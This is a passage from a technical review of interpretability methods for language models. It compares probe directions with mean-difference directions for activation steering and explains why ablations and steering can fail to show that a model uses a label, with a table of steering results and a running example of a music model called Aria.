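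Sadeghi and Becker tested this on the same labels and models as in their pooling comparison. Their family of directions runs from a noise-cancelling probe to the mean difference:

w_λ is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ cancels more of this variation, while a very large one leaves the direction of the mean difference almost unchanged. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per entry within a class. To compare directions fairly, they scale each push so that every direction changes the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

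The truthfulness measure was how far steering moved the true answer ahead of the best false one. The sentiment measure was the shift from negative to positive words after an unfinished review. The steering columns give each effect as a ratio to the effect of steering with the mean difference, so 1 means the two are equally strong.

| Label | Model | Best probe AUROC | Steering at τ | Steering at 10τ | Steering at 100τ |
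|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Probes worked best between τ and 3τ, while steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ. The mean difference was a mediocre probe, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. For truthfulness, the best probe direction steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and label, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe direction was.

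Which direction steers best is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%, but the probe used whole reviews while steering used short prompts. When both used the same text, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The study also calculated its directions from a formula, so the numbers may not apply to probes trained step by step, such as Aria's.

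The mean difference can be less effective for steering than an average of probes. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the mean difference separated the classes best but achieved a steering score of only 0.156. The average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict between instructions, reached 0.530.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account. They show that a small push changes the probability of the words or notes that express a label by approximately

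capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the push changes the output scores. Responsiveness is the square root of P(1 − P), where P is the total probability that the relevant tokens already have. If Aria gives E flat a probability of 1%, responsiveness is 0.10, compared with 0.50 at a probability of 50%. Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the scores and the tokens that express the label, so a negative value means that the push suppresses the label.

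In four language models, the output was sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions, which varied with the context. Shafran and Geva then trained probes restricted to the most sensitive directions for each concept. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Most of the information the ordinary probes used was therefore still available in directions that affect the later layers.

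All of Aria's steering directions came from probe weights, so the weak result for mode might reflect a poor choice of direction more than a lack of influence. Steering along the difference between average activations in major and minor chorales would be an easy check.

### When an intervention has no effect

A model may use the label even if an intervention has no effect, because it may hold the same information in several places. Suppose two components each send a signal of 1 in C minor and 0 in C major, and a later layer produces E flat whenever the total is at least 1. Ablating one component in a C minor piece leaves a total of 1, so the output does not change. Patching one component from a C minor piece into a C major piece raises the total from 0 to 1, so the later layer produces E flat. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this kind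 of disagreement between patching and ablation in an idealised model.

A backup component may be inactive until the main component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) points out that testing single components in the intact model may not distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. Its method first removes the main components, then looks for others whose removal has become more damaging. On a GPT-2 small task where researchers had already identified the backups, the method found them with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that left the model intact.

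Backups are especially likely for a whole-sequence label because the evidence is spread over many tokens. If an experimenter removes the key from the last token at layer 10, attention at layer 11 can copy it again from earlier tokens. A convincing ablation of key in Aria would remove the key direction at every position and layer, and compare the result with removing a random direction. Silberschein and colleagues report no ablation.

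A push can also make some answers more truthful and others less, so the effects may cancel in the average. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered a truth label perfectly, but small pushes along its direction had no effect in two of the settings tested. To check for cancellation, the researchers also chose the sign of each push according to the true label, but they could rule it out for only one of the label's two values.

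Steering can fail even when the model needs the information. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors made by medical language models. A probe could detect these errors, but steering did not correct them. Linearly erasing the same information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and the drop was specific to the erased direction. The authors suggest that this direction is entangled with the computation the task requires.

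A successful intervention can also mislead, by producing the right output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such mechanisms in language models to test methods for detecting them, and also found possible cases in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Averaged probes are harder to test because the experimenter computes the average outside the model. Adding αv at one of T positions shifts the average by αv/T, while adding it at all of them shifts the average by αv. A large change at one token can therefore shift the average as much as small changes at every token, but the model may respond differently to each. In Aria, key steering worked best when applied at all positions, but mode steering worked best when limited to the last bar. If a direction from an averaged probe fails at the last token, the experimenter should try it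 at other positions before concluding that Aria does not use it.
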